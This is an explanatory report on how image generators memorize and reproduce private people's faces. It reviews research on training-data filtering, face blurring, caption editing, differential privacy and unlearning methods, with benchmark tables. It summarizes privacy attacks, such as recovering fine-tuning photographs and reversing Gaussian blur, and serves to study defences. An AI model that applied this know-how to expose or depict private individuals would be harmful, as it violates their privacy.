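Uploading a photograph works whether or not the person was in the training data, so preventing memorization does not stop a determined abuser who has one. It can still prevent likenesses when users have no photograph or do not intend to depict anyone.

Suppose the amateur runner with hundreds of captioned race photographs starts to receive threats and persuades the race organizers to take the pictures down. Someone looking for one to upload may now find nothing, but a model that learned his face before the removal can still draw him by name. Memorization therefore defeats removal, the one precaution that works against uploads, though only for the few private people who have enough pictures for a model to learn their faces.

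Fine-tuning can let a model draw a person by name even when there aren't hundreds of photographs of them. The person who makes the fine-tuned variant needs about 20 pictures, but the people who download it need none. Thousands of strangers can then generate the face by typing the word or name the maker chose, and deleting the original pictures from the web won't reverse this.

An uploader knows that the face belongs to someone and can ask for permission or go ahead without it. The baker who asked for a smiling woman with a loaf has no such choice, because nothing suggests that the woman on the leaflet is real. The baker would never see a consent warning at the upload button, and a rule against deceiving people would not apply, because the baker is deceived too.

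If a model reproduces the woman's face unasked, she is unlikely to find out. Victims of uploads often don't know either, particularly if the user keeps the picture private, but in those cases someone chose the photograph, and the company running the service may have a record of it. Here there is no such user or upload to trace. She would have to come across the leaflet, recognize herself, and then persuade a developer to search its training data.

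Fine-tuned models can also reveal the pictures used to fine-tune them. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning and amplified the difference to steer generation towards those pictures. They counted a picture as recovered if its similarity to an extracted image exceeded 0.6 on SSCD, a copy-detection score.

With four to six pictures of an object, they recovered 45% of the training pictures from DreamBooth models and 18% from LoRA models. Under a stricter cutoff of 0.7, they recovered 25% and 4%. They also tried ten tuned models that people had posted on Hugging Face with the training pictures. At the looser cutoff, they recovered 38% from the DreamBooth models and 11% from the LoRA models.

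The controlled experiments used objects and paintings, so the rates for faces could differ. Most of the deepfake variants on Civitai are LoRA files, which leaked least, and Wu and colleagues found that training pictures became harder to recover as their number grew. Still, the pictures used for fine-tuning may never have been public. A former partner who fine-tunes a model on private photographs and shares the file could also be sharing some of the photographs.

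Randomly altering the pictures during fine-tuning reduced recovery from 35% to between 3% and 8% in one test, but it made the model's output largely unusable. Recovery could also help a victim, because a recovered photograph would be strong evidence that somebody had used her pictures to build the model.

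## Can private faces be kept out of the training data, and at what cost?

Filtering private faces out of the training data can prevent a model from rendering someone from their name or reproducing their face unasked, since both depend on what was in that data. It does not prevent a model from copying a likeness from a photograph that a user supplies. How well filtering works depends largely on whether software can find private people in billions of pictures.

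### What the filters missed in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues tested this on DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion web images and captions that researchers released in April 2023. It overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, and users have downloaded it or its smaller versions about 2.2 million times. Its curators meant it for academic research, but their licence doesn't forbid commercial use. It is unknown whether any commercial image generator has trained on it.

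The audit covered a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million pairs, which the team downloaded in April 2025. To find résumés, they used software to read the text inside images and then checked the results by eye. They counted a résumé only if an online profile or news article matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city and university. That left 168, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 in the whole collection. Many showed a portrait next to the person's name. The sample also held passports, driving licences and credit cards.

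CommonPool's curators had tried to protect faces. They ran a free face detector, SCRFD, over the pictures and stored the position of every face it found. The download program blurs those areas by default, but a user can switch the blurring off or use the stored positions to cut the faces out.

*DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced the collection, reports a test of the detector on 3,293 hand-checked images. SCRFD found all the clearly visible faces in 90.5% of the images that had any, and Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, did so in 93.8%. The test's other error rates imply that about 16% of the images showed a real face. At that rate, a billion images would include 160 million with faces. SCRFD would miss at least one face in about 15 million of them, and Rekognition in about 10 million. The SCRFD estimate is based on only about 50 images with missed faces, so the true number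 could easily be a quarter higher or lower.

Hong and colleagues measured the gap differently. They ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images and inspected the 1,445 in which it reported a face but SCRFD had not. Real human faces appeared in 854, and the rest were drawings or false alarms. That is 8.5 million images per billion, or between 100 and 119 million in the whole collection. Their per-billion figure is lower than 15 million because it leaves out images in which SCRFD found some faces but missed others, as well as faces that Rekognition also missed.

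Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20, too few for most friends to recognize the person. But some were large and clear. The missed faces were also darker on average than the detected ones, and younger by Rekognition's estimate. The curators had found no difference between groups when they checked for bias, but they checked only the central face in each picture, which SCRFD detected every time.

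A missed face matters most when the caption names the person. Hong and colleagues found 142 examples that linked a full name to someone's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and 139 of them showed a face. The face detector SCRFD found no face in 20 of those, or one in seven, so they would have gone into training with the name and the unblurred face together.

### Children's photographs and opting out

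In June 2024, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2024) reported 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported 190 of Australian children. One of the Australian photographs shows two boys, aged three and four, in front of a mural. Its caption gives their full names, ages and the name of their preschool in Perth, details that did not seem to appear anywhere else online. Another came from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" so that it would not appear in searches.

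The researchers had looked at fewer than 0.0001% of the pairs, or under 6,000. They don't describe a random sample, so the rate can't be scaled up to the whole dataset. Hong and colleagues' sample can be scaled up, and 48 of its 854 images with missed faces clearly showed a child under 13, which suggests roughly 6 million such images in CommonPool.

A preschooler with one captioned photograph has far fewer pictures in the data than the older models needed to draw someone by name, and Human Rights Watch doesn't report getting any of these children's faces out of a model. The dataset itself is the more certain exposure, since anyone could find the boys' names next to their picture. Human Rights Watch also argues that training on many real children makes a model better at drawing children, which helps someone with a photograph of one particular child make a convincing fake. About 50 girls in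 Melbourne reported sexual fakes made from their social media pictures. If Human Rights Watch is right, removing a few hundred photographs barely helps, and a developer would have to leave out nearly all pictures of children.

LAION removed the photographs of children that it knew about. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed that photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children were gone from the new version of the dataset. But LAION argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures off the web, and that this was the best protection.

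That advice has some merit, because LAION-5B and CommonPool contain links, not pictures. Every link in CommonPool worked when its curators built it, but 21.4% of those in Hong and colleagues' sample had failed about two years later. Anyone who downloads the collection now won't get those pictures, but earlier downloaders may still have them, and models may already have trained on them. The audit also traced a military document showing a social security number to a social media account in its owner's name, but CommonPool had picked up the image from a second site, so deleting the original would not have removed the copy.

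Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool, offers a tool people can use to find and remove their own pictures. As with OpenAI's opt-out list, the schoolteacher would first have to suspect that she is affected. She would then have to repeat the search for every other dataset, and she can't search the private ones at all. Her school could instead add a robots.txt file, which sites use to ask automated programs not to collect their pages. Common Crawl follows such files, but CommonPool draws on Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, before many sites added restrictions against AI training. The program that downloads CommonPool's images doesn't check robots.txt and checks only for a tag that the site has to attach to each image.

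### Removing duplicates

Repeated photographs are the easiest to extract, so removing the repeats is an obvious defence against memorization. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, the study that recovered the Lotz portrait, tested this on CIFAR-10 by removing 5,275 of the 50,000 pictures and training a new diffusion model on the rest. The researchers concluded that this was not a complete solution, but expected it to work much better for models like Stable Diffusion, in which they had found a much stronger link between repetition and extraction.

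How many copies of a picture are removed depends on what counts as a duplicate. When CommonPool's curators collected links, they first removed only entries with the same address and caption, so a portrait that appeared on two websites stayed in twice. Finding altered copies takes better tools. *DataComp* compares two such tools on a standard copy-detection test, each set so that 90% of its matches were correct. A program built to detect copies found 80% of them, while CLIP, the general-purpose model that many dataset builders use, found 2%. A looser CLIP setting finds more copies but also discards many pictures that aren't copies.

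Filtering the training data does little harm to recognition models, and sometimes improves them. These models sort pictures into categories or match them with text. *DataComp* reports the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP models trained on a pool of 128 million image-text pairs. Accuracy was 17.6% without any filtering, 20.0% after moderate removal of duplicates left 86 million pairs, and 22.7% after aggressive removal left 30 million. When the curators had already discarded pairs whose text and image matched poorly, moderate removal made almost no difference, and aggressive removal lowered accuracy from about 29% to 25%.

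Deduplication does little to stop a model from memorizing identities. Four hundred different photographs of the amateur runner are not duplicates, so the model can still learn his face from them. Deduplication also leaves in most of the print-on-demand listings.

### Blurring and covering faces

Blurring goes further because it hides the face in every photograph where software finds one, but it slightly lowers the accuracy of image-recognition models. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2022) used Rekognition software, followed by paid workers, to mark 562,626 faces in 17% of ImageNet's images. In 500 images from the ten categories with the most faces, Rekognition missed 43 faces, and 19 were still unmarked after the workers had finished. Across a range of networks trained on the altered images, blurring the faces lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage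 points, and covering them with a grey box lowered it by 0.3 to 1.0.

*DataComp* reports similar results for CLIP models trained on web pictures. Blurring faces reduced ImageNet accuracy from 20.9% to 19.6% with one way of selecting the data, and from 28.7% to 28.2% with another. Such small losses are unsurprising, since a network can recognize a barber's chair even when the customer's face is blurred.

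Blurring also hides less than it appears to. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which spreads the information around without necessarily destroying it. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, exploited this. Given a blurred picture $y$ and the blurring program $G$ with its settings $p$, they searched for the picture that would give the same result when blurred:

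$$x^* = \arg\min_x \lVert y - G(x, p)\rVert$$

The search starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the picture to shrink the difference. Real blurring programs round their results, which makes the search harder, so the team rebuilt two common programs to let it estimate how each adjustment would change the output.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not measure how well people could be recognized from restored faces. Instead, they tested whether software could read restored numbers. The attack raised accuracy from 57% to 84% on photographs of house numbers and from 35% to 88% on licence plates. Stronger blurring made the attack less effective, but it still raised licence plate accuracy from 26% to 60%. Pixelization, which replaces each block of a picture with its average colour, resisted the attack completely, because many different pictures have the same averages.

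The attacker in these tests knows the exact blurring program, its settings and the blurred area, which is realistic for datasets whose builders publish their code. This knowledge matters little for CommonPool, because anyone who wants a face can download the original, unblurred picture. An attacker who has only a trained generator would probably have to make it reproduce a blurred photograph almost exactly before trying to undo the blur.

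Developers can hide faces more securely without losing much more accuracy. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained recognition models on pictures with faces treated in several ways, including replacing the whole face with its average colour. In this table, the middle column is for a CLIP-style model trained on 2.1 billion image-text pairs, and the last is for a model that estimates people's body positions. Higher scores are better in every column.

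| Treatment of faces | ImageNet accuracy | CLIP-style model, ImageNet accuracy | Body position, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 64.8% | 63.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.0% | 64.4% | 61.7 |
| One average colour | 75.4% | 64.8% | 61.2 |
| Black box | 75.1% | 64.4% | 61.0 |

The largest loss is in the task that concerns people.

### The cost to models that draw faces

An image generator has to draw people, and hiding faces removes the examples it would learn from. *DataComp* warns that blurring may do more harm to image generators. *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (Berrada, Verbeek and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct measurement. It trained an existing generator, OASIS, on three sets of photographs with the faces blurred. OASIS takes a map that labels each region of the picture, such as road, tree or person, and fills it in with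 realistic detail.

They compared their results with those OASIS's developers had reported for the original photographs, using two measures. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better). The second measures how well a separate program can recover the requested map from the generated picture (higher is better).

| Photographs | FID, original faces | FID, blurred faces | Map match, original faces | Map match, blurred faces |
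|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff | 17.0 | 18.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| ADE-20K | 28.3 | 29.1 | 53.5 | 49.6 |
| Cityscapes | 47.7 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 71.6 |

FID worsened by 1.8, 0.8 and 0.3 points. The loss on COCO-Stuff was about 11%, which is modest but real, while the Cityscapes difference is small enough that it could be chance variation between training runs. The team's new generator, also trained on blurred faces, scored 13.6 on COCO-Stuff, so better design can make up for losses of this size.

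These figures barely measure how well the model draws faces, however, because Berrada and colleagues calculated FID against the blurred photographs. A generator that smeared every face would match those photographs. OASIS also takes a map as input, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a written prompt.

None of these studies trained a text-to-image model on web pictures with every face hidden and then tested it on portraits. Such a model would probably produce smeared faces, because a diffusion model's estimates are averages of its training pictures. The baker who asked for a smiling woman with a loaf would then get a woman with no recognizable face, whether a real person's or an invented one.

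The detector would miss some faces, and the model would learn what a clear face looks like from those alone. Each missed face would influence the model more than it would have without the filter. Hong and colleagues cite recent evidence that removing personal information can lead a model to memorize what is left.

A developer could instead hide the scraped faces and add portraits of people who had agreed to their use. Yang and colleagues found that networks pretrained on blurred pictures later learned to classify features of unblurred CelebA faces about as well as networks pretrained on the originals, which gives some reason to think this could work. But those networks only recognized images, and a generator may need many more clear faces to draw people of every age and background well. The same result suggests that a user could fine-tune a generator trained without clear faces to draw them.

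### Replacing people or leaving them out

A generator could learn from pictures in which invented faces replace the real ones. *Unsafe2Safe* (Dinh and Jin, 2026) automates this kind of replacement for whole pictures. A model that handles both images and text looks for private details and writes two captions, one complete and one without identifying details. A language model turns the second caption into an editing instruction, which an image editor uses to redraw the picture. The editor can change a person's face and body, as well as a poster or name badge in the background.

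Dinh and Jin used face embeddings to measure how similar the faces in the edited pictures were to the originals. On photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the similarity was 0.20 after their edits and 0.44 after edits by a tool that replaces only faces. The difference was much greater for writing in the pictures. Its similarity to the original was about 0.13 after Dinh and Jin's edits and 0.81 after the other tool's, which left the writing mostly unchanged.

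The effect on performance varied by task. A model that sorts pictures of objects stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the 94.3% accuracy it reached with the original photographs. The accuracy of a model that recognizes indoor scenes fell from 83.9% to between 77.1% and 80.7%, probably because the editor changed parts of the room as well as the people. Captioning became slightly worse, and answering questions about pictures improved. The first step also missed some people, since the inspecting model flagged only 85% of images with faces in a separate test.

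Dinh and Jin tested models that recognize and describe pictures, and did not train an image generator on the cleaned data. Replacement looks more promising for generators than blurring, because the model would still learn from complete, realistic faces. If every photograph of the amateur runner received a different invented face, his name would no longer be linked to any one face. But one of the editors Dinh and Jin used is built on Stable Diffusion 3, so a real face that this model had memorized could reappear in somebody else's photograph in the cleaned data. Some collections of invented faces have already turned out to resemble real people.

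The crudest filter is to drop every picture that contains a person. Yang and colleagues mention a dataset without people that other researchers collected in 2021. For web data, the loss would be large. The face detector SCRFD reported a face in about 25% of the images that Hong and colleagues sampled, although the curators' test suggests that only about 16% actually contain one. A developer who relied on SCRFD would discard a quarter of the data and still miss 15 million images with faces per billion.

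Removing pictures that contain people would also affect some subjects much more than others. In ImageNet, people appear in 59% of the pictures of clothing and 48% of the pictures of musical instruments, but in fewer than 2% of the pictures of birds. A generator trained on the remaining pictures might draw sparrows well but be poor at showing how someone holds a violin. It would also be useless for most advertising, illustration and family pictures.

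A narrower rule could remove only pictures of children, or only those that pair a clear face with a name. This would remove much less data, but it requires software that can judge age, and Hong and colleagues warn that automatic age estimates may be biased. They labelled the children in their sample by hand, which is impossible for billions of images.

### Taking names out of captions

To render a person by name, an image model needs training data that links the name to the face, and a developer can break that link by changing the caption and leaving the picture alone. In the 12.8 million image-caption pairs that Hong and colleagues examined, software flagged a person's name in 1.3 million captions, though many of these matches were wrong. The team separately searched for 48,000 well-known people and found them in about 113,000 pairs. Even allowing for the errors, most of the names in captions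 probably belong to people outside that list.

A developer could therefore keep the names on such a list and delete the rest. The model could still draw presidents and film stars, but the man asking for his former coworker would get an invented woman. The rule would also delete some names that don't belong to private people. The audit team had to exclude Peter Pan, clothing brands and the rapper 50 Cent, whose name can also be a price.

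The evidence that removing names from captions works is indirect. The Flux models draw fewer people by name than the SDXL models, and edited captions are one unconfirmed explanation. Plainer captions reduced copying in Gu and colleagues' experiments, so removing names should also slightly reduce image memorization.

Removing names from captions won't prevent a likeness that doesn't depend on a name. The shop model behind "Unisex T-Shirt" would come out exactly as before. Names also appear inside the pictures, on badges, screenshots and posters. The software reported names in the text of 3.3 million of the sampled images, more than twice as many as in captions, though again with many errors. A model that writes new captions from the pictures may copy these names back in unless the developer instructs it not to, as Dinh and Jin did for their second caption.

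### Training with a privacy guarantee

All these filters rely on finding the right pictures first. Differential privacy doesn't. It limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. If $D$ and $D'$ are two training sets that differ by one picture, and $M$ is the training procedure, then for any set of possible outcomes $S$,

$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

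With $\epsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, adding the teacher's portrait to the training data can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. A model that would almost never produce her portrait without training on it would therefore still almost never do so after training on it.

The guarantee weakens quickly as a person's pictures accumulate, because $\epsilon$ is multiplied by the number of pictures. For the former coworker with 20 photographs, the factor of 2.7 becomes $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which is practically no protection. A developer can set the limit per person instead, but would then have to run face recognition on the whole dataset to find which pictures show the same person.

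With the usual method, the program calculates at each training step how each picture would adjust the model's parameters, shortens any adjustment longer than a limit $C$, adds the adjustments together, and then adds random noise to every parameter. This is a problem for large models because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the limit on each picture stays the same. With the 890 million parameters of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and noise of size $C$ on each, the total length is about 30,000 times $C$. A batch of 2,000 pictures can contribute at most 2,000 times $C$, so the noise is about 15 times larger than the pictures' largest possible combined adjustment. Random noise partly cancels out over many steps, but the model still learns much less from the same data.

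*Privacy Distillation* (2023) reports that private training had worked only for diffusion models with few parameters, and that even these produced far worse pictures than models trained the ordinary way. That ruled it out for models the size of Stable Diffusion. As far as their developers have disclosed, the image generators people use today were not trained to give a privacy guarantee.

### What developers disclose

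Outsiders can't tell which of these filters the developers of commercial generators used. OpenAI says in its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 that it uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information from training data", but doesn't specify whether a face counts as personal information, or whether it blurs faces, edits captions or removes duplicates. It also gives no figure comparable to the 90.5% that CommonPool's curators published for their detector. The safety tests in the card measure whether the system produces forbidden pictures, not what the filtering removed or missed.

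The card also lists information that users provide as a training source, but does not specify whether this includes the photographs they upload. If it does, a pupil who uploads the teacher's portrait to request a picture of her in a cell could add that portrait to the training data, even if her school had never put it online.

Human Rights Watch could look for children in LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and Hong and colleagues could count the missed faces in CommonPool only because that dataset was public too. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs may lead developers who fear legal trouble to disclose even less, though they note that most were already disclosing little.

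## Can a trained model be made to forget a face, and at what cost?

Filters work only before training. If the amateur runner finds that a finished model can draw him by name, the developer can either train a new model without his pictures or change the existing one to stop it from drawing him. The second option, which researchers call *unlearning*, takes seconds or minutes instead of weeks, but it often damages the model's pictures of other people, and further training can undo it.

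### Retraining without the pictures

A model retrained without any pictures of the runner can't have learned his face, so nobody has to search it for traces of him. But the developer first has to find every picture of him, including those with a nickname in the caption or no name at all.

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) estimates that retraining Stable Diffusion 2 would take roughly 150,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 1,000 graphics processors running for more than six days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $300,000, and retraining for the next person who asked to be removed would cost the same again.

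A developer could instead collect requests and leave out all the pictures when it next trains a model from scratch. This adds little cost, but the runner would have to wait while people went on using the old model.

Some methods try to reach the same result by continuing the existing model's training. One of them is SISS, which Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, describe and test. Suppose the training set has $n$ pictures, of which $k$ show the runner. The average loss over the other pictures is

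$$L_{\text{others}} = \frac{n}{n-k}\,L_{\text{all}} - \frac{k}{n-k}\,L_{\text{runner}}$$

A developer can lower this by making the model fit the whole collection well while fitting his pictures badly. Unlike the methods that start from a name, SISS targets particular photographs, so it could in principle apply to the woman on the baker's leaflet, but someone would have to identify her photographs first.

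### Teaching the model to avoid a name

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) continues the model's training with a new target for one name. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model. At each step, the copy estimates the noise in a partly finished picture $x_t$ twice, once with the name $c$ as the prompt and once with no prompt. The model in training then learns to give this answer whenever it receives the name:

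$$\varepsilon^*(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\varepsilon^*(x_t, c) - \varepsilon^*(x_t)\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon^*$ is the frozen copy's estimate. The first term is the estimate with no prompt, so training on that term alone would make the name meaningless. The bracket is the direction towards the runner's face, which the name adds to the estimate. The minus sign reverses that direction, and $\eta$ sets how far the model moves away from that face.

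In the earlier example with two numbers for pictures, the estimate is 0 without a prompt and +1 with the name. With $\eta = 1$, the new target is 0 − 1 × (1 − 0) = −1. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided estimate is then −7.5 instead of +7.5. An operator can get much the same effect by reversing guidance while sampling, but ESD changes the weights, so a user who downloads the model can't turn the erasure off in the settings.

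The formula contains no photograph of the runner, because the frozen copy supplies the direction. The developer needs only his name.

ESD's weakness is that a blank prompt doesn't specify a person. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) generated 250 pictures from the names of removed celebrities and counted how many contained a face. With ESD, between 66% and 74% did, depending on how many people they had removed. A test that checks only whether software still recognizes the celebrity would count a picture with no face as a success, even though the user asked for a person.

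*Anchor replacement* gives the name a new meaning, usually a generic one such as "a man" or "a person". *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) does this by generating 64 pictures of a celebrity from prompts such as "Cyberpunk digital art of Brad Pitt's face with neon reflections", then editing each one using the same prompt with "a man" in place of the name. The model is then trained on the pairs to draw the edited version. For the runner, the result would resemble the invented face that a retrained model would probably draw.

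Evidence on which anchor works best is mixed. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that mapping every removed concept to the same generic anchor harms other concepts more than necessary. *SELECT* (2025) compared using "a person" as the anchor for every celebrity with choosing an anchor for each one, using a score out of 100 that combines how well the model forgets the removed people and how well it keeps the others. The individual anchors raised the score from 82.0 to 88.0 with one removal method but lowered it from 87.3 to 86.3 with another.

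### Editing the weights directly

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no further training. It changes the cross-attention layers, where a table of weights $W$ converts each word's embedding into numbers that the image network uses. UCE looks for a change $\Delta$ to that table that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)\,c_1 - W c_* \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta\, C_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the removed name, $c_1$, produces what the anchor, $c_*$, used to produce, and the second is small when the names to keep, $C_0$, produce the same numbers as before. A formula gives the best $\Delta$ in one calculation.

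A simplified case shows why such an edit affects other people. Scale $c_1$ to length 1 and ignore the second term. The smallest change that moves the name all the way to the anchor is $\Delta = W(c_*-c_1)c_1^\top$. For any other name, $c_0$, it shifts the result by

$$\Delta c_0 = (c_1\cdot c_0)\;W(c_*-c_1)$$

When a name is removed, other names shift in proportion to the dot product of their embeddings with the removed name's, so a name with a product of 0.9 shifts nine tenths as far as the removed name does. This can help when two names refer to the same person. Removing "Thandiwe Newton" should also largely remove "Thandie Newton", whose embedding is almost identical. But if a private individual called Michael Jordan asked a developer to remove his name, doing so would also remove the basketball player.

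The second term limits this spillover for the names to keep, but *SPEED* (2025) proves that some error remains and grows with the number of people removed. SPEED's own method allows only changes that leave the protected embeddings exactly as they were. But each word's embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, so protecting 768 independent embeddings would rule out any change. SPEED therefore protects mainly the names that an edit would disturb most.

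Mass Concept Erasure (MACE) also deals with the words around the name. Farashah and colleagues explain that in CLIP's text encoder, each word's embedding includes information from the words before it. In the prompt about Brad Pitt, even the embedding of "reflections" therefore contains some information about him. MACE edits the weights so that the surrounding words have roughly the effect they would if a generic term replaced the name. It then trains a LoRA correction that weakens the name's influence on the picture.

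*SPEED* compares these methods when a developer removes 10, 50 or 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. The researchers used the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a program that recognizes about 2,300 famous faces, to check pictures of the removed people and of 100 others. In the original model's pictures, it recognized about 90% of both groups. The FID column shows how much the pictures for 1,000 everyday captions differ from the original model's.

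| Method | People removed | Removed people still recognized | Other people recognized | FID | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 10 | 0.2% | 71% | 84 | 1.5 seconds |
| UCE | 50 | 0% | 32% | 210 | 1.8 seconds |
| UCE | 100 | 0% | 21% | 185 | 2.1 seconds |
| MACE | 10 | 1.6% | 88% | 37 | 3.5 minutes |
| MACE | 50 | 3.4% | 84% | 45 | 16 minutes |
| MACE | 100 | 4.8% | 80% | 50 | 29 minutes |
| SPEED | 10 | 1.8% | 89% | 30 | 3.8 seconds |
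| SPEED | 50 | 3.5% | 88% | 39 | 4.2 seconds |
| SPEED | 100 | 5.9% | 86% | 45 | 5.0 seconds |

UCE removed 100 people perfectly, but it also lost most of the others, and its pictures of everyday scenes changed drastically. MACE and SPEED kept most of the others but left a few of the people they were meant to remove recognizable. SPEED's developers ran the comparison, so its narrow lead over MACE deserves some caution, but the gap between UCE and the other two is too large to explain that way.

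A hundred people is still a small number for a developer with millions of users, and both of the better methods got worse on every measure as the number of people grew.

### Removing a face without a name

None of this helps with a generator that takes a face embedding instead of a name. Cancino Estrada and colleagues developed a method for such generators and tested it on Arc2Face, which inserts the embedding in place of a word in the fixed phrase "photo of a … person".

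Their method, Proximity-guided Identity Unlearning (PIU), combines ESD with an anchor. Arc2Face always draws somebody, so the researchers argue that pushing a person towards the unprompted estimate would alter other features and reduce quality. They chose another person as the anchor instead. If $f$ is the person to remove and $a$ is the anchor, the model learns to give this answer when it receives $f$:

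$$\varepsilon^*(x_t, a) - \eta\,\big[\varepsilon^*(x_t, f) - \varepsilon^*(x_t, a)\big]$$

The first term steers the model toward the anchor, and the second steers it away from whatever distinguishes the removed person from the anchor. In the main test, $\eta$ was 1. A separate loss, with ten times the weight, penalizes any change in how the model draws people it should keep.

An anchor who looks too much like the removed person leaves the face almost unchanged, while one who looks too different can degrade the images, so the team chose anchors whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to the removed person's. To make the removal work beyond a few exact photographs, they also trained on random mixtures of the person's embeddings. They changed only the cross-attention layers that responded most to identity, which hold 4.29% of the model's parameters.

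The photographs came from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits that Arc2Face had trained on. The set has no names, so the researchers grouped 27,996 photographs into 9,683 people by how similar their embeddings were. They then picked 50 people by hand, balanced by race and gender, with an average of 15 photographs each. They used about two thirds of each person's photographs for unlearning and the rest for testing. They removed each person separately, starting from the original model every time.

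They measured the average cosine similarity between the generated faces and the real person's average embedding. They also calculated a removal score, which is the share of retained people's pictures that matched the right person, divided by 0.01 plus the share of the removed person's pictures that still matched that person. The best possible score is 100. WID, in the table, is an earlier method for the same kind of generator.

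| Method | Similarity, removed person | Similarity, retained people | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 | 89 |

PIU reduced the similarity between the generated faces and the removed person from 0.78 to 0.31, while the similarity for the retained people fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. An automatic score for face image quality went from 0.76 to 0.75. A second face recognition network, which Arc2Face does not use, gave nearly the same similarities. The adapted UCE also reduced the similarity, but the generated faces were still closer to the removed person than to anyone else in the set.

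In this collection, similarities above 0.6 almost always meant the same person, and the boundary between same and different people was around 0.4. An average of 0.31 therefore indicates a different person. But the anchor's similarity to the removed person was only about 0.2, so the new faces still somewhat resembled the removed person. Since 0.31 is an average, some pictures may also have scored above 0.4.

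Smaller tests on ten people showed a conflict between removing one person's face and preserving the others. Without the loss that protects the others, the removed person's similarity fell to 0.05, but the retained people's dropped to 0.23 as their faces drifted towards the anchor's. When the researchers doubled the weight on that loss, the retained people's similarity stayed at 0.71, but the removed person's rose to 0.38.

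PIU's anchor is another real person in the dataset, so pictures that once resembled one person now resemble the anchor. The scores don't measure this problem. A developer using this method for private individuals would need anchors who had agreed to be used, or invented faces checked against real ones.

The experiment removed one person at a time, all of them celebrities in Arc2Face's training data. The average for retained people could also hide damage to a brother or lookalike, whose embedding would be close to the removed person's.

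### What removal does to other people

The most useful benchmark for removal by name is *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), which covers 50 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion draws reliably, balanced by gender and ethnicity. After each removal, the researchers prompted the model for pictures of the removed person, 15 random celebrities, and the five celebrities whom ChatGPT judged most similar to the removed one. They scored the pictures with the GIPHY detector and calculated FID by comparing all the generated pictures with MS-COCO photographs.

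| Model | Removed person not recognized | Random others recognized | Similar others recognized | FID | Seconds per removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unchanged | 10.3% | 78.7% | 82.2% | 130 | – |
| Concept Ablation (anchor replacement) | 71.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 120 | 531 |
| ESD | 96.8% | 78.1% | 68.6% | 84 | 798 |
| UCE | 99.7% | 86.6% | 81.4% | 117 | 76 |
| MACE | 97.3% | 89.9% | 89.5% | 120 | 91 |

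MACE has the best balance. But three of the four edited models apparently draw random celebrities better than the unchanged model does. Removing a person is unlikely to cause that, so differences of ten points between rows may reflect the test itself. Comparing random and similar celebrities within one row is safer. The unchanged model did 3.5 points better on similar celebrities than on random ones, whereas ESD did 9.5 points worse and UCE 5.2 points worse.

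ESD's low FID is probably misleading as well. The reference photographs show everyday scenes, so a model that often leaves out the face may score better than one that draws the portrait the user asked for.

Wei and colleagues also measured how much more closely pictures of "a person" resembled pictures of men than pictures of women. The difference rose from 0.005 to 0.012 after ESD and to 0.010 after MACE, but fell to 0.002 after UCE.

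According to *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), removing one face easily disturbs similar ones because all faces share much of their structure in the model. The paper used FID to measure how much pictures of four celebrities changed after an existing method removed Bruce Lee. The FID was between 5 and 7 for Marilyn Monroe, Melania Trump and Anne Hathaway, and 13 for Tom Cruise, the only man among them. A new method, which tries to separate Lee's particular features from what faces have in common, cut Cruise's figure to 5.9, still the highest of the four. Four people are too few to prove a pattern, but removing the runner could plausibly affect other men more than women.

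Few studies could detect unintended damage to a model's images of private individuals. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* checks for such damage on four film stars, and the GIPHY detector recognizes only celebrities. Neither test would show whether removing one amateur runner made the model worse at depicting another.

### What a person has to ask for and supply

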